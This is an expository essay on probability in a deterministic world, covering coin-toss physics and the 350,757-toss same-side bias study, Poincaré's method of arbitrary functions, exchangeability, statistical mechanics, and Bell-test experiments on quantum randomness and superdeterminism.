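The mathematician Joseph Keller (1986), in *The Probability of Heads*, worked out how the landing depends on the launch. His coin has no thickness, starts heads up, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing, as if in sand. Let u be its upward speed, f the number of turns it makes per second, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The coin stays in the air for about 2u/g seconds, so the number of turns it makes is

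N = 2uf/g.

It lands heads if N is within a quarter of a whole number, and tails otherwise.

Diaconis watched typical tosses under a strobe light and found that the coin made about 38 turns per second. A coin that rises one foot leaves the hand at 8 feet per second and spends half a second in the air. If it starts heads up, it makes 19 turns and lands heads. At 39 turns per second, an increase of less than 3 percent, it would make 19.5 turns and land tails. At 40 it would land heads again.

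Keller drew a diagram with the upward speed along the bottom and the spin up the side, so that each point represents a possible toss. Curves divide the diagram into alternating strips of heads and tails, which get narrower as the upward speed increases. A strip is one turn per second wide for a toss that rises one foot, and half as wide for a toss that rises four feet. One person's tosses form a cloud of points. If the cloud covers many strips and is fairly even from one strip to the next, about half of it lies on heads. Keller proved that this share approaches 1/2 as the cloud moves towards higher speeds, whatever its shape, provided that a continuous probability density describes it. His coin always starts heads up, so the proof doesn't rely on any symmetry between heads and tails at the launch.

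Symmetry can even give the wrong answer. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, discuss how thick a coin must be to land on its edge a third of the time. The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have answered immediately that the thickness should be 0.354 times the diameter, which is correct if all orientations in space are equally probable. But a coin that spins end over end passes through only a circle of orientations, so the answer is 0.577. Mahadevan and Yong tossed thick coins and confirmed the second figure.

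### A small bias, and 350,757 tosses

Real coins also wobble. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery calculated that this gives a slight advantage to the side that starts on top. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) illustrates their model with an imaginary arrow that sticks out of that side and points straight up at the launch. During the flight, the arrow circles around the axis of the coin's angular momentum, which stays fixed, and keeps a constant angle ψ to it. In a perfect end-over-end toss the axis is horizontal, ψ is 90°, and the arrow points above the horizontal half the time and below it half the time. If the axis is tilted, the arrow's circle no longer reaches straight down. The arrow's height is

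cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ,

where θ says how far round the circle the arrow has gone. The first term is positive unless ψ is 90°, so the starting side is on top for more than half of the flight. When ψ is 60°, for example, it is on top 60.8 percent of the time.

If the hand catches the coin at an effectively random point of the circle, the probability that it lands on the side it started on is

1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

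for any ψ between 45° and 135°. This gives 0.502 at 85° and 0.510 at 80°. Below 45° the coin only wobbles and always lands the way it started. From high-speed film of 27 tosses, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery estimated that people's coins should land on the starting side about 51 percent of the time.

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers recalls that he and his colleagues thought it would take about 250,000 tosses to detect such a small same-side bias. They made 350,757. Forty-eight people tossed coins of 44 kinds, and some people did so in "marathons" of up to 12 hours (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025, *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*). They tossed in sequences of about 100, choosing the first starting side at random and then starting each toss from the side on which the last one had landed. They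 caught the coins in their hands and filmed themselves.

The coins landed with the starting side up 178,079 times, or 50.77 percent of the time. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 50.60 to 50.94 percent, meaning that, given the data and a flat prior, the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying in that range. Heads came up 50.01 percent of the time, with no sign that any kind of coin favoured heads or tails.

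The bias varied far more between tossers than between coins. Individual rates of same-side landings ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 percent, and chance explains only part of that range. The bias also shrank with practice. The team estimated that the same-side rate began at about 51.5 percent and that the bias might almost disappear after 10,000 tosses, perhaps because people learn to toss with less wobble, though tiredness could also play a part. Leaving out the four people with the highest rates reduced the overall figure to 50.60 percent. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced the results, though the team considered this unlikely. An informal replication by another researcher, in which 820 people made ten tosses each, found a rate of 50.87 percent.

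The preprint of *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023) calculates that someone who knew the starting side could win an average of $19 from 1,000 one-dollar bets. That edge is smaller than a casino's at single-zero roulette but larger than a casino's against a perfect blackjack player.

These results are good evidence for the objection to Laplace. Before anyone thought about wobble, people had no reason to favour the starting side, so a reasonable credence in a same-side landing was 1/2. Presumably coins already landed on that side slightly more often, because the frequency depended on how people tossed them and not on what people believed. But the results don't show that the tosses were undetermined, since the model that predicted the bias is deterministic.

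### How a wheel turns uneven pushes into even shares

Keller's argument is a version of an older one, the *method of arbitrary functions*. In *Calcul des probabilités* (1912), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined a wheel divided into many equal sectors, alternately red and black. Someone spins it fast, and it stops with one sector next to a fixed pointer. Poincaré showed that the probability of red is very close to 1/2, even though we know almost nothing about how hard people push.

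Suppose the wheel has 20 red and 20 black sectors, alternating and each 1/40 of a turn wide, and a croupier called Rosa always gives it between 10 and 20 turns. She prefers gentle spins, so the density of her spins (the share per turn) falls in a straight line from 0.2 at 10 turns to zero at 20. The first sector to reach the pointer after 10 turns is red, and 0.4994 percent of her spins end there. The black sector after it gets 0.4981 percent, because slightly longer spins are slightly rarer. The difference is the same for all 200 red-black pairs between 10 and 20 turns, so red gets 50.125 percent of her spins in total.

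Another croupier, Hugo, prefers hard spins, and his density rises from zero at 10 turns to 0.2 at 20. He gets red 49.875 percent of the time. Rosa and Hugo have opposite habits, but their results differ by only a quarter of a percentage point. If the wheel had one red half and one black half, Rosa would get red 52.5 percent of the time and Hugo 47.5 percent.

Poincaré proved that the total shares of red and black differ by less than

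M × A × ε,

where ε is the width of a sector, A is the largest angle through which the wheel can turn, and M is a limit on how steeply the density rises or falls. As the sectors become narrower, the difference tends to zero. The mathematician Eberhard Hopf developed the method further in the 1930s.

The argument still depends on the limit M. The density can have almost any overall shape, but it must not change much from one sector to the next. A croupier who could give the wheel exactly 10.01 turns every time would always get red, just as Diaconis's machine can always get heads. Poincaré acknowledged that if we knew nothing about the density, we could not calculate anything.

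The assumption also explains how a player can beat a casino. Live Science's *Physics Knowledge Can Tilt the Odds of Roulette* reports that Michael Small and Chi Kong Tse found that a player who knows where the ball is at the start, and how fast it is moving relative to the wheel, can overcome the usual odds. For this player, the possible launches no longer spread evenly across the pockets.

### Where does the smooth spread come from?

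If the spread of Rosa's pushes is a matter of physical probability, the method has only moved the problem from the wheel to her arm. Some of its supporters hoped to avoid this by considering ever faster spins, because at unlimited speed any continuous density gives equal shares. The philosopher Michael Strevens objects in *Probability Out Of Determinism* that people can spin a wheel only so fast, and that what would happen at faster speeds can't explain what happens at the speeds they reach.

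Strevens uses frequencies instead. On his account, red has a probability of 1/2 on this wheel if three conditions hold:

- In any small range of speeds, half the speeds lead to red.
- In nearly all long series of actual spins, the speeds are smoothly spread.
- This smoothness is *robust*, meaning that it would nearly always have been there in further spins, or in the same spins made in slightly different circumstances.

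He adds robustness because a frequency can be an accident. He imagines a universe in which people draw 10,000 balls from an urn that is half red and half white, and 90 percent of the draws happen to be red. He also imagines a country that has had 200 presidents, 20 of them called James. A simple frequentist would have to say that the probability of drawing a red ball was 90 percent and the probability of a president being called James was 10 percent. But another 500 draws would probably have produced about 250 red balls, and there is no reason to expect that further elections would have produced one James in ten.

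Coin tosses are different. Strevens argues that human bodies vary in a way that would give almost any long series of tosses smoothly spread speeds, no matter who made it or when they began. The exact spread may change from day to day, for example as a tosser gets tired, but it stays smooth, which is enough for the coin to land heads about half the time.

A casino also needs the results of successive spins to be independent. If Rosa copied each push exactly from the one before, her results would be all red or all black for as long as she kept it up, even if her pushes were smoothly spread over the years. Strevens shows that the results are independent if pairs and longer groups of successive speeds are smoothly spread too, even if the pushes themselves are not independent. Rosa may tend to follow a hard push with another hard one, provided she can't repeat it to within a fraction of a sector.

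This explains well why casinos are profitable. The constant causes are the narrow pockets and the imprecision of human arms, and both would exist even if nobody had beliefs about roulette. But this doesn't fully explain why the speeds of people's spins and tosses vary as they do. Strevens traces the smooth spread of speeds to how human bodies work and to statistics about the states people are in before they spin or toss. In a deterministic world those states have earlier causes, so the explanation has to take some facts about starting conditions for granted.

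### De Finetti's exchangeability

De Finetti thought that probability exists only in people's heads, but he still had to make sense of the statement that a bent coin has an unknown chance of landing heads. His solution was *exchangeability*. A person's credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable if they don't depend on the order of the results. For example, she has the same credence in heads-heads-tails as in heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads.

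For example, Ines started with Laplace's rule of succession, so her credence in heads-heads-tails was 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Her credence in heads-tails-heads was 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12.

De Finetti proved that if a person's credences are exchangeable for a series that could go on for ever, there is exactly one way of spreading credence over the numbers p from 0 to 1 such that, for any particular series of n tosses with k heads,

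C(series) = ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dF(p).

Here F describes how the credence is spread over the values of p, and the integral averages over those values. The formula p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) is the probability of the series if each toss independently has a chance p of landing heads. So the person bets exactly as if she believed the coin had a fixed chance of heads but was unsure what it was. For Ines, F is flat, and the average of p²(1 − p) is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, as before. But she needn't believe in chances. De Finetti could treat "the unknown chance of heads" as a convenient way to describe credences in which order doesn't matter.

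The theorem holds only for a series that could continue indefinitely. Suppose you are about to draw both balls from a bag that holds one red and one black. Red-black and black-red are equally probable, so your credences are exchangeable. But they don't match any mixture of independent draws, because every such mixture gives some probability to drawing the same colour twice, which is impossible here.

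A person whose credences are exchangeable is also certain that the frequency of heads will settle to some limit in the long run, and F gives her credences about what that limit is. This certainty concerns only what she expects, so it doesn't explain why actual frequencies hold steady. The theorem would still be true if the coin behaved normally for 1,000 tosses and then landed tails for ever after, as Tom suspected it might. Tom's credences aren't exchangeable, because he thinks it matters whether a toss comes before or after the thousandth.

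Order matters in Bartoš and colleagues' data. The same-side bias shrank with practice, so someone who knew this should have expected more same-side landings among a person's early tosses than among the later ones. A judgement of exchangeability can therefore lead to worse predictions, and whether it does depends on the coin and how the person tosses it. Strevens makes a similar complaint about de Finetti's view in general. If scientists project their own credences onto the world, we still want to know which physical facts make this so fruitful with some systems and not with others.

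A subjectivist can fairly reply that physics should explain how coins behave, and that a theory of probability only has to account for what people mean by "probability". But the physics of coins and wheels relied on a smooth spread of starting conditions, and in some sciences such a spread looks very much like part of the theory.

### Probability in the theory of gases

The main example is *statistical mechanics*, which explains heat and the behaviour of gases by the motions of molecules. In its classical form, the molecules obey Newton's laws, which physicists treat as deterministic here despite cases like Norton's dome. Suppose someone removes a partition that has confined a gas to the left half of a box. The gas spreads through the whole box, and nobody sees it go back. Yet Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, so they also allow the gas to gather in the left half again.

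Counting the arrangements shows why we don't see this happen. With 100 molecules, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to distribute them between the two halves of the box. Just one of these puts every molecule on the left, while about 96 percent put between 40 and 60 there. A real box of gas contains far more molecules, so near-even splits make up an even larger share of the arrangements.

To turn the counting into a prediction, physicists have to treat the arrangements as equally probable. More exactly, they use a space in which each point gives the position and momentum of every molecule. Modern philosophers usually present Ludwig Boltzmann's version of the theory with this postulate: if a system starts somewhere in a region R of this space, the probability that it starts in a smaller region r inside R is r's share of R's volume. For a gas in the left half of a box, almost all the volume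 consists of states from which the gas spreads out.

Emery notes that the choice of volume matters. If physicists spread the probability evenly over energy instead of momentum, the predictions would be wrong. As with the thick coin and the cube factory, we can't work out which measure to use from ignorance alone.

### Can an event have a chance if it is already determined?

In her survey of the dispute, Emery distinguishes two arguments that the probabilities of statistical mechanics are chances, meaning objective probabilities. One is that we can use them to work out what to expect of a gas, so they must be objective. Emery thinks this argument is weak, because we could also work out what to expect from a reasonable person's degrees of belief.

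The other argument repeats the casino objection with an example in which no person tosses anything. Physicists explain why we never see a gas gather in half of its box by saying that this is extremely improbable. If that explains what gases do, the probability can't be a fact about us, because a gas would behave the same way if there were no people.

One can resist this argument by denying that the probabilities explain anything. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer points out that the exact starting state of a gas, together with the laws, already explains why it spread. Tim Maudlin has proposed that we need only say that nearly all starting states lead to spreading, without calling this a probability. Emery answers that scientists, past and present, routinely give probabilistic explanations, so we should accept them unless we have a good reason not to. Schaffer's explanation also seems incomplete.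 A list of the exact starting states of a million gases would explain why each one spread, but not why it was unsurprising that they all did.

Lewis and Schaffer deny that a deterministic world can contain chances between 0 and 1, partly because of the Principal Principle. Past events and the laws of nature usually count as admissible evidence under this principle. Someone who knew all of them in a deterministic world could deduce how a coin will land, so their credence in heads should be 0 or 1. But if the chance were 1/2, the principle would also require a credence of 1/2. Hoefer and others reply that such complete knowledge is inadmissible, like a time traveller's report, because it reveals the outcome without relying on its chance.

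Schaffer also relies on what he calls the *realization principle*, under which an event has a chance greater than zero only if it happens in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to now. In a deterministic world, the laws and the history allow only one future, so every other future has a chance of zero.

Emery points out that defenders of deterministic chance can accept a weaker principle, which requires only the same *macroscopic* history, meaning the history we could describe without mentioning individual molecules. Many different arrangements of molecules fit the history of a coin up to the moment of the toss, and some of them lead to heads and others to tails. So she thinks Schaffer's side has to show that the stricter principle is the right one. But the weaker principle seems to allow chances between 0 and 1 for microscopic events in the past, which is odd because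 most people would regard those events as settled. Emery replies that, on the most common view, physics contains no fundamental distinction between past and future.

In "Emergent Chance" (2015), Christian List and Marcus Pivato similarly argue that a world can be deterministic at the level of particles and indeterministic at the level of coins, because one macroscopic history can have several macroscopic continuations. Chance then belongs to a level of description, much as temperature is a real property of a room but not of a single molecule. Their opponents can answer that there appear to be several continuations only because the coarser description leaves information out. Determinism doesn't settle whether chances exist at the level of coins, since that depends on whether we count facts at that level as facts about the world in their own right.

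### What could a deterministic chance be?

Emery finds that each of the main objectivist accounts can make room for deterministic chances, though none does so without difficulty.

A frequentist can define the probability of a starting state as how often gases actually start in such states. This works for boxes of gas, but not for the universe, which has only one starting state.

David Albert and Loewer apply Lewis's best-system account to the whole universe. Their summary, which they call the *Mentaculus*, contains the deterministic laws, the statement that the universe began in a very orderly state, and a uniform probability distribution over all the exact states that fit this description. In principle it yields a probability for every event, including coin tosses, so it also supplies the starting conditions that Strevens takes for granted in his explanation. But on a best-system account,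 the distribution belongs in the summary partly because gases spread out. Emery asks whether the distribution can then also explain why they spread out.

Propensities look unsuitable, since a determined coin has no tendency to land in more than one way. Heather Demarest suggests that one genuinely chancy event brought the first state of the universe into existence, and that all other chances derive from it. This rescues the propensity theory, but nobody can repeat or observe that event, and if it counts as part of the world's history, determinism didn't hold at the very start.

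### Myrvold's middle position

The philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold argues in *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021) that the probabilities of statistical mechanics are *epistemic chances*, which are neither pure chances nor pure credences. A reasonable person with limited information might have any of a range of credences about the exact initial state of a system. Combined with the actual laws of physics, each of these credences implies a probability for a later outcome. If all the reasonable credences lead to nearly the same probability, that probability is the outcome's epistemic chance.

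Suppose, for example, that two gamblers at Poincaré's wheel have never seen the croupier before. One expects gentle spins and spreads his credence as Rosa's spins were spread, while the other expects hard spins, like Hugo's. They disagree considerably about how far the wheel will turn, but the physics of the wheel brings their credences in red to 0.50125 and 0.49875. The gamblers are this close before they have seen a single spin, whereas Ines and Tom needed 1,000 tosses.

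An epistemic chance depends partly on physics, so people can be wrong about it. Anyone who thought a coin was equally likely to land on either side, whichever side it started on, was mistaken because they had overlooked the wobble, even if their beliefs about human thumbs were reasonable. But an epistemic chance also depends on what a person with limited information could reasonably believe, so Laplace's demon would not need it, and it is not a chance on Emery's strict definition. Myrvold must also say which credences are reasonable, and coherence is not a strict enough test, because a gambler could be coherent and still be certain, without any evidence, that the croupier will give the wheel exactly 10.01 turns.

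Myrvold's account explains why reasonable people should expect red about half the time. But for red to come up that often, the croupier's actual pushes must be spread across the sectors, whatever people reasonably believe about them.

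## What do experiments on entangled particles show about determinism?

Coins, wheels and gases obey laws that physicists treat as deterministic, so their probabilities must come from something else, such as the spread of starting conditions. In quantum theory, the probabilities are part of a law, the *Born rule*, which the German physicist Max Born proposed in 1926. A quantum state gives each possible result of a measurement a number called an *amplitude*, and the probability of the result is the square of the amplitude's size. If a photon is polarised at an angle θ to a filter, its amplitude for getting through is cos θ, so it gets through with probability cos²θ, which is 0.75 at 30° and 0.5 at 45°.

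If a thousand photons in the same state meet a filter at 45° to their polarization, about half get through, and nothing in quantum theory distinguishes them from the rest. In a 1935 paper, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that the theory was incomplete. Physicists call any properties it leaves out *hidden variables*. Laplace had attributed all randomness to missing knowledge, and Einstein hoped that quantum randomness had the same source.

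Physicists can prepare two photons in an *entangled* state, which describes the pair but gives neither photon a definite polarisation of its own. In the simplest case, each photon has a probability of 1/2 of passing a filter at any angle. But if both meet filters at the same angle, either both pass or neither does, however far apart they are. On its own, this agreement seems to support Einstein, because the obvious explanation is that the photons left the source with matching lists of what would happen at each angle. But in 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that such lists can't explain the results when the filters are at different angles.

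### The limit on ready-made results

The simplest version of Bell's argument is the *CHSH inequality*, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, each receive one photon of a pair and choose between two filter angles. Suppose the photons carry complete lists. Let a be +1 if Alice's photon would pass at her first angle and −1 if it would not, and let a′ be the same for her second angle. Define b and b′ in the same way for Bob. Now consider

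S = ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. So S is +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs cannot be more than 2.

Nobody can measure all four products on one pair, because each photon meets only one filter. Alice and Bob therefore measure ab on some pairs, ab′ on others, and so on, then add up the averages. This method relies on two assumptions. *Locality* here means that Alice's result does not depend on which filter Bob chooses, and Bob's does not depend on which filter Alice chooses. *Freedom of choice* means that the choice of filters is statistically independent of the lists, so the pairs measured in each way are a fair sample of all the pairs.

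Determinism is not among the assumptions. Suppose chance at the filter partly determines whether a photon passes. As long as that chance does not depend on the other filter, all the chance events could take place at the source instead, with their outcomes added to the lists, without changing the frequencies. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, point out that the bound therefore applies to every local theory, whether or not the theory involves chance.

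Quantum theory predicts a violation of the bound. Under the Born rule, the probability that both photons in this entangled state give the same result is cos² of the angle between the filters. Suppose Alice's filters are at 0° and 45° and Bob's are at 22.5° and −22.5°.

| Product | Alice's filter | Bob's filter | Probability of the same result | Average of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0° | 22.5° | 0.854 | 0.707 |
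| ab′ | 0° | −22.5° | 0.854 | 0.707 |
| a′b | 45° | 22.5° | 0.854 | 0.707 |
| a′b′ | 45° | −22.5° | 0.146 | −0.707 |

Since S subtracts the last average, it comes to 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83 (exactly 2√2). We can also treat this as a game. Alice and Bob win if their results agree, except with the fourth combination of filters, where they win if their results differ. With ready-made lists they can win at most 75 percent of the time, but with entangled photons they should win 85.4 percent.

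### Closing the loopholes

Over several decades, experimenters found averages above 2, but the early results had other possible explanations. If the two sides were too close together or the measurements too slow, a signal could have carried information about one setting to the other side. If the detectors missed many photons, the ones they caught might not have been typical. In 2015 three teams each closed both loopholes in a single experiment. One team used electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart, and the other two used photons. The 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics recognised work on such tests.

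Storz, Schär and colleagues at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, repeated the test with *qubits*, in this case small electrical circuits with two quantum states, and reached an average of 2.07 (*Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, 2023). Kulikov, Storz and colleagues then improved the apparatus and used it to turn poor random numbers into nearly perfect ones (*Experimental randomness amplification*, 2026).

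Their two qubits were 30 metres apart, each cooled to about 0.015 degrees above absolute zero. In each trial, the apparatus entangled them by sending a single microwave photon through an aluminium tube. A random bit on each side then selected one of two measurements. Each trial ended before light could travel from the random number generator on one side to the place where the other side's result was recorded, a trip of about 110 nanoseconds. The team ran 1,342,177,280 trials in about nine hours and counted every one. The average of S was 2.271, which corresponds to winning the game 78.4 percent of the time. With so many trials, chance variation in S would be only about 0.0001.

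### Making good random numbers from bad ones

A Bell test needs random settings before it can produce randomness. The ETH team therefore assumed only that its settings were hard to predict. Under this assumption, someone who knew all the earlier bits, and anything else available beforehand, could guess each new bit correctly with a probability of at most 50.75 percent. The excess over 50 percent, here 0.75 percentage points, is the *bias*.

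In 1986 Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani proved that no ordinary calculation can reliably reduce such a bias. For example, suppose we combine the bits in pairs, writing 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. If the source slightly favours making every second bit match the one before, the new bits favour 0 by the same amount. Other calculations have similar weak points, because the bias can depend on the earlier bits.

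Bell's argument provides a way around this, but with biased settings it needs a different inequality. Write each setting and each result as 0 or 1, and suppose a pair's list gives 0 on both sides when both settings are 0. There are three possibilities for the rest of the list:

- Bob's result at setting 1 is 1, so settings 0 and 1 give the results 0 and 1.
- Alice's result at setting 1 is 1, so settings 1 and 0 give the results 1 and 0.
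- Both results at setting 1 are 0, so settings 1 and 1 give the results 0 and 0.

(The first two can both be true.) With fair settings, double zeros at settings 0 and 0 therefore can't be more frequent than these three events together. With a bias of up to 0.75 percentage points, each combination of settings has a probability between 0.4925² and 0.5075², whatever the list, so the double zeros can be at most 6.2 percent more frequent than the other three events together. In the ETH experiment the excess was larger, so ready-made lists could not explain the results even if the settings were slightly predictable from the lists.

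The results were therefore partly unpredictable. The team fed them into an *extractor*, a fixed calculation that combined them with more bits from one of the weak generators. Altogether it used 5,368,709,120 poor bits to produce 45,025,658 good ones, or about one for every 119. The good bits are unbiased, except for a failure probability of 10⁻¹². An earlier preprint on the experiment, *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024), reported 20,431,465 bits from the same number of trials. The published paper uses a different kind of extractor and a new security proof.

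The proof treats the qubits and their control electronics as a black box that an adversary might have built, but it relies on the weak generators, the recording devices and the computer that processed the results. The limit of 0.75 points is also an assumption. Tests on the generators were consistent with it, but no test can measure what an unknown predictor might know. The team also could not verify by inspection that the output was unpredictable because, as Kulikov and colleagues point out, a published book of random digits may pass every statistical test, yet anyone with a copy can predict the next digit.

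The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Colorado Boulder already run a public beacon that uses a Bell test to generate and broadcast random numbers for uses such as selecting jury candidates. Its apparatus measures 250,000 pairs of entangled photons per second. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2025) report in *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* that the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first 40 days, producing 512 bits with each success. The beacon also publishes a chain of digital fingerprints so that outsiders can check that nobody tampered with the calculation.

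### Unpredictable results in a deterministic world

The experiments rule out the local hidden variables that would have explained the correlations most simply, but they do not show that nothing determines the results. NIST therefore claimed too much when it announced the beacon, recalling Einstein's remark that God does not play dice and adding that scientists have since "proved that Einstein was wrong".

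What experiments on entangled particles show about prediction depends on the assumptions that experimenters can choose their settings freely and that nobody can send a message instantaneously, according to *Can observed randomness be certified to be fully intrinsic?* (Dhara, de la Torre and Acín, 2018).

Suppose Alice had a table for each pair of photons that correctly gave both results for every combination of filters. If her photon's result never depended on Bob's filter and his never depended on hers, the tables would be ready-made lists, and the average of S could not exceed 2. So in some tables, the result on one side must change with the filter on the other side. Someone who had such a table in advance could learn something about the distant filter from the nearby photon's result, before light from that filter could arrive. Nobody can have all the tables in advance, then, if messages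 cannot travel faster than light.

This argument allows for such tables. A deterministic world could contain a fact about what every photon will do, provided nobody could learn it in time. Wolpert's theorem also restricts predictors inside the world without settling whether the world is deterministic, but the restriction here covers particular, repeatable measurements, and people can use it to run a lottery.

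A determinist therefore has to give up locality or freedom of choice.

### Faster-than-light influences

The results can still be determined if Bob's choice of filter affects Alice's photon faster than light could carry the influence. Bohm's theory, for example, is deterministic and reproduces the standard quantum predictions. In *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics*, Bera, Acín and colleagues (2016) adopt the usual view that quantum randomness does not come from missing knowledge, but acknowledge that some readers may prefer Bohm's theory.

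The usual objection comes from relativity. If two events are so far apart that light cannot travel from either to the other, observers in relative motion can disagree about which happened first. An influence between them would seem to need one privileged frame of reference to settle the order, and no experiment has detected such a frame. The influences would also have to be arranged so that nobody could use them to send a message.

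Experimenters have looked for influences with a finite speed. A team led by Daniel Salart measured entangled photons 18 kilometres apart while the Earth's rotation carried the apparatus through different orientations. Any influence would have had to travel at least 10,000 times as fast as light. Del Santo and Gisin report that later tests raised this minimum to about 5 million times the speed of light for some privileged frames. But experiments with two particles can't rule out an even faster influence.

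An argument using four particles covers influences of every finite speed. Suppose Alice measures first, then Debbie, and then Bob and Charlie so nearly at the same time that no influence can pass between them. Any remaining connection between Bob's and Charlie's results must then be local. If the influences also can't be used to send messages, a certain sum of correlations among the four sets of results is at most 7. Quantum theory allows about 7.2. Experimenters don't need to know the speed of the influence to test this, because no term in the sum combines Bob's result with Charlie's. If Charlie waits until Bob's influence has had time to arrive, his delay cannot change the statistics of the other three, because he could use such a change to send a message. The same is true if Bob waits for Charlie.

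Nobody has done this test yet. If the quantum prediction holds, as it has in every Bell test, an influence with a finite speed would allow faster-than-light messages. Determinists who want to avoid such messages would then need influences with no speed limit, as in Bohm's theory.

Relativity is a serious objection, but it isn't clear that giving up determinism avoids it. The bound of 2 also applies to local theories that involve chance, so saying that the photons behave by chance does not explain why the results match so well. Some philosophers, including Tim Maudlin, conclude that Bell's theorem shows that physics is nonlocal, whether or not it is deterministic. Others try to save locality by denying that each measurement has a single result, or that causes always come before their effects.

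### Superdeterminism

The other way to keep determinism is to deny that the settings are independent of the particles. With a pair whose list is +1 for all four filters, Alice and Bob win the game for three combinations of filters and lose for the fourth. If such pairs were never measured with the fourth combination, and pairs whose lists win with it always were, Alice and Bob would win every time without any influence between the photons. Theories in which settings and particles are connected in this way are called *superdeterministic*.

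Ordinary determinism doesn't imply this. In a deterministic world, earlier events fix Alice's choice and the photon's list, but the two could still be as unrelated as the results of two roulette wheels. Bell invented the word "superdeterministic" for theories without any free variables. He expected a serious deterministic theory to include chaotic or pseudorandom processes whose results would be "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand", though he admitted he had no theorem to prove it.

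Philosophers disagree about how widely to apply the term "superdeterministic". *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) restricts it to certain deterministic theories with local hidden variables. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) applies it to any theory in which random sampling systematically fails to give representative samples. Under this broader definition, even an indeterministic theory could be superdeterministic, for example if a statistical fluke made all the samples misleading.

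They compare this with the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which predicted a Republican victory from a sample of 2.4 million voters. Franklin Roosevelt won easily. The sample consisted mostly of wealthy people, so a better sampling method would have helped. In a superdeterministic world, no sampling method would help, because the sample could match the population in every observable respect and still be misleading.

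This is why Maudlin thinks that denying the independence of settings would undercut the whole scientific method. If photons can be matched to filters in this way, patients in a drug trial might be matched to pills. A superdeterminist can answer that independence fails only for entangled particles, but then has to explain why. The theory must also make the matching imperfect by the right amount, since perfect matching would give S an average of 4 and quantum theory never gives more than 2.83.

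Experimenters have made superdeterminism harder to believe by using light from distant stars and quasars to choose the measurement settings. A common cause of the settings and the photons' behavior would have to lie far back in the history of the universe and still match each change in that light to a pair of photons in a laboratory. This doesn't refute superdeterminism, since everything in the universe may share a common past.

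Defenders of superdeterminism, including Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer, think it is worth developing because it could preserve local causes. In 2023, Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky published a model that answers the complaint that superdeterminism needs an absurdly complicated beginning. In their model, every point of space contains its own internal copy of the universe, which evolves by Bohm's deterministic laws. The copies don't interact, but they all start out the same, so events at distant points stay coordinated. This starting condition is simple to state, but the model requires infinitely many hidden universes. Waegell and McQueen conclude that superdeterminism is conspiratorial, and "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific.

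Milder conspiracies are easier to test. The ETH results exclude local theories in which someone could use the lists and everything else known beforehand to guess each setting with up to 50.75 percent accuracy. Quantum theory also predicts correlations that no local theory can reproduce in an experiment without any choice of settings. Three experimenters form a triangle, each pair receives particles from a separate source, and each experimenter always makes the same measurement. But the proof assumes that the three sources are independent, which a thorough superdeterminist would also deny.

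### Could a better theory improve the predictions?

Bell's theorem leaves open whether some future theory might predict outcomes slightly better than quantum theory does. For example, the Born rule might give a photon a probability of 1/2 of passing, while some further fact about the photon would raise this to 3/4. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argue that no such fact exists. They assume that quantum theory is correct, though possibly incomplete, and that experimenters can choose their settings freely.

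Their proof uses a chain of measurements. Suppose Alice can set her filter to 0°, 30° or 60°, and Bob can set his to 15°, 45° or 75°. By the Born rule, an entangled pair gives the same result at neighbouring angles, such as 0° and 15°, with probability 0.933. At 0° and 75°, the two ends of the chain, the results are opposite with the same probability.

Now suppose the extra information gives Alice's photon a 75 percent probability of passing at 0°. Bob's result at 15° differs from hers only 6.7 percent of the time, so his photon must have a probability of at least 68.3 percent of passing there. At each further step along the chain the probability can fall by at most another 6.7 points, which leaves at least 41.5 percent at 75°. But Bob's result at 75° is nearly always the opposite of Alice's at 0°, so it can't be more than 31.7 percent. The extra information has led to a contradiction. (Strictly,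 the error rates are averages over everything the information might reveal, but the conclusion is the same.)

A longer chain has smaller steps, and the extra information can improve predictions even less. With three filters on each side, someone with that information could guess a result correctly at most 70 percent of the time on average. The limit falls to about 56 percent with ten filters and 50.6 percent with a hundred, and it approaches the quantum prediction of 50 percent as more are added. Colbeck and Renner then extend the argument from entangled pairs to every measurement on a fully specified quantum state.

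If the theorem is right, no further knowledge about a radium atom would improve on the probability of decay that the Born rule gives. Quantum theory would then be objectively the best way to predict such events. But there are several objections to the theorem.

The most important objection concerns what "free" means. Colbeck and Renner require a free setting to be uncorrelated with everything outside its future, where "future" means the region that light from the choice could reach. This rules out any dependence of Alice's photon on Bob's filter, even a hidden one that nobody could use to send a message. Bohm's theory therefore fails their test of freedom, although people in a Bohmian world could choose their settings independently of the particles' starting positions. Colbeck and Renner reply that Bell himself described free variables as having implications only in this kind of future. Even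 if he did, a critic can still say that their assumption combines free choice with locality. They write that the universe is not deterministic, yet in the same paper they grant that "we can never rule out that the universe is deterministic".
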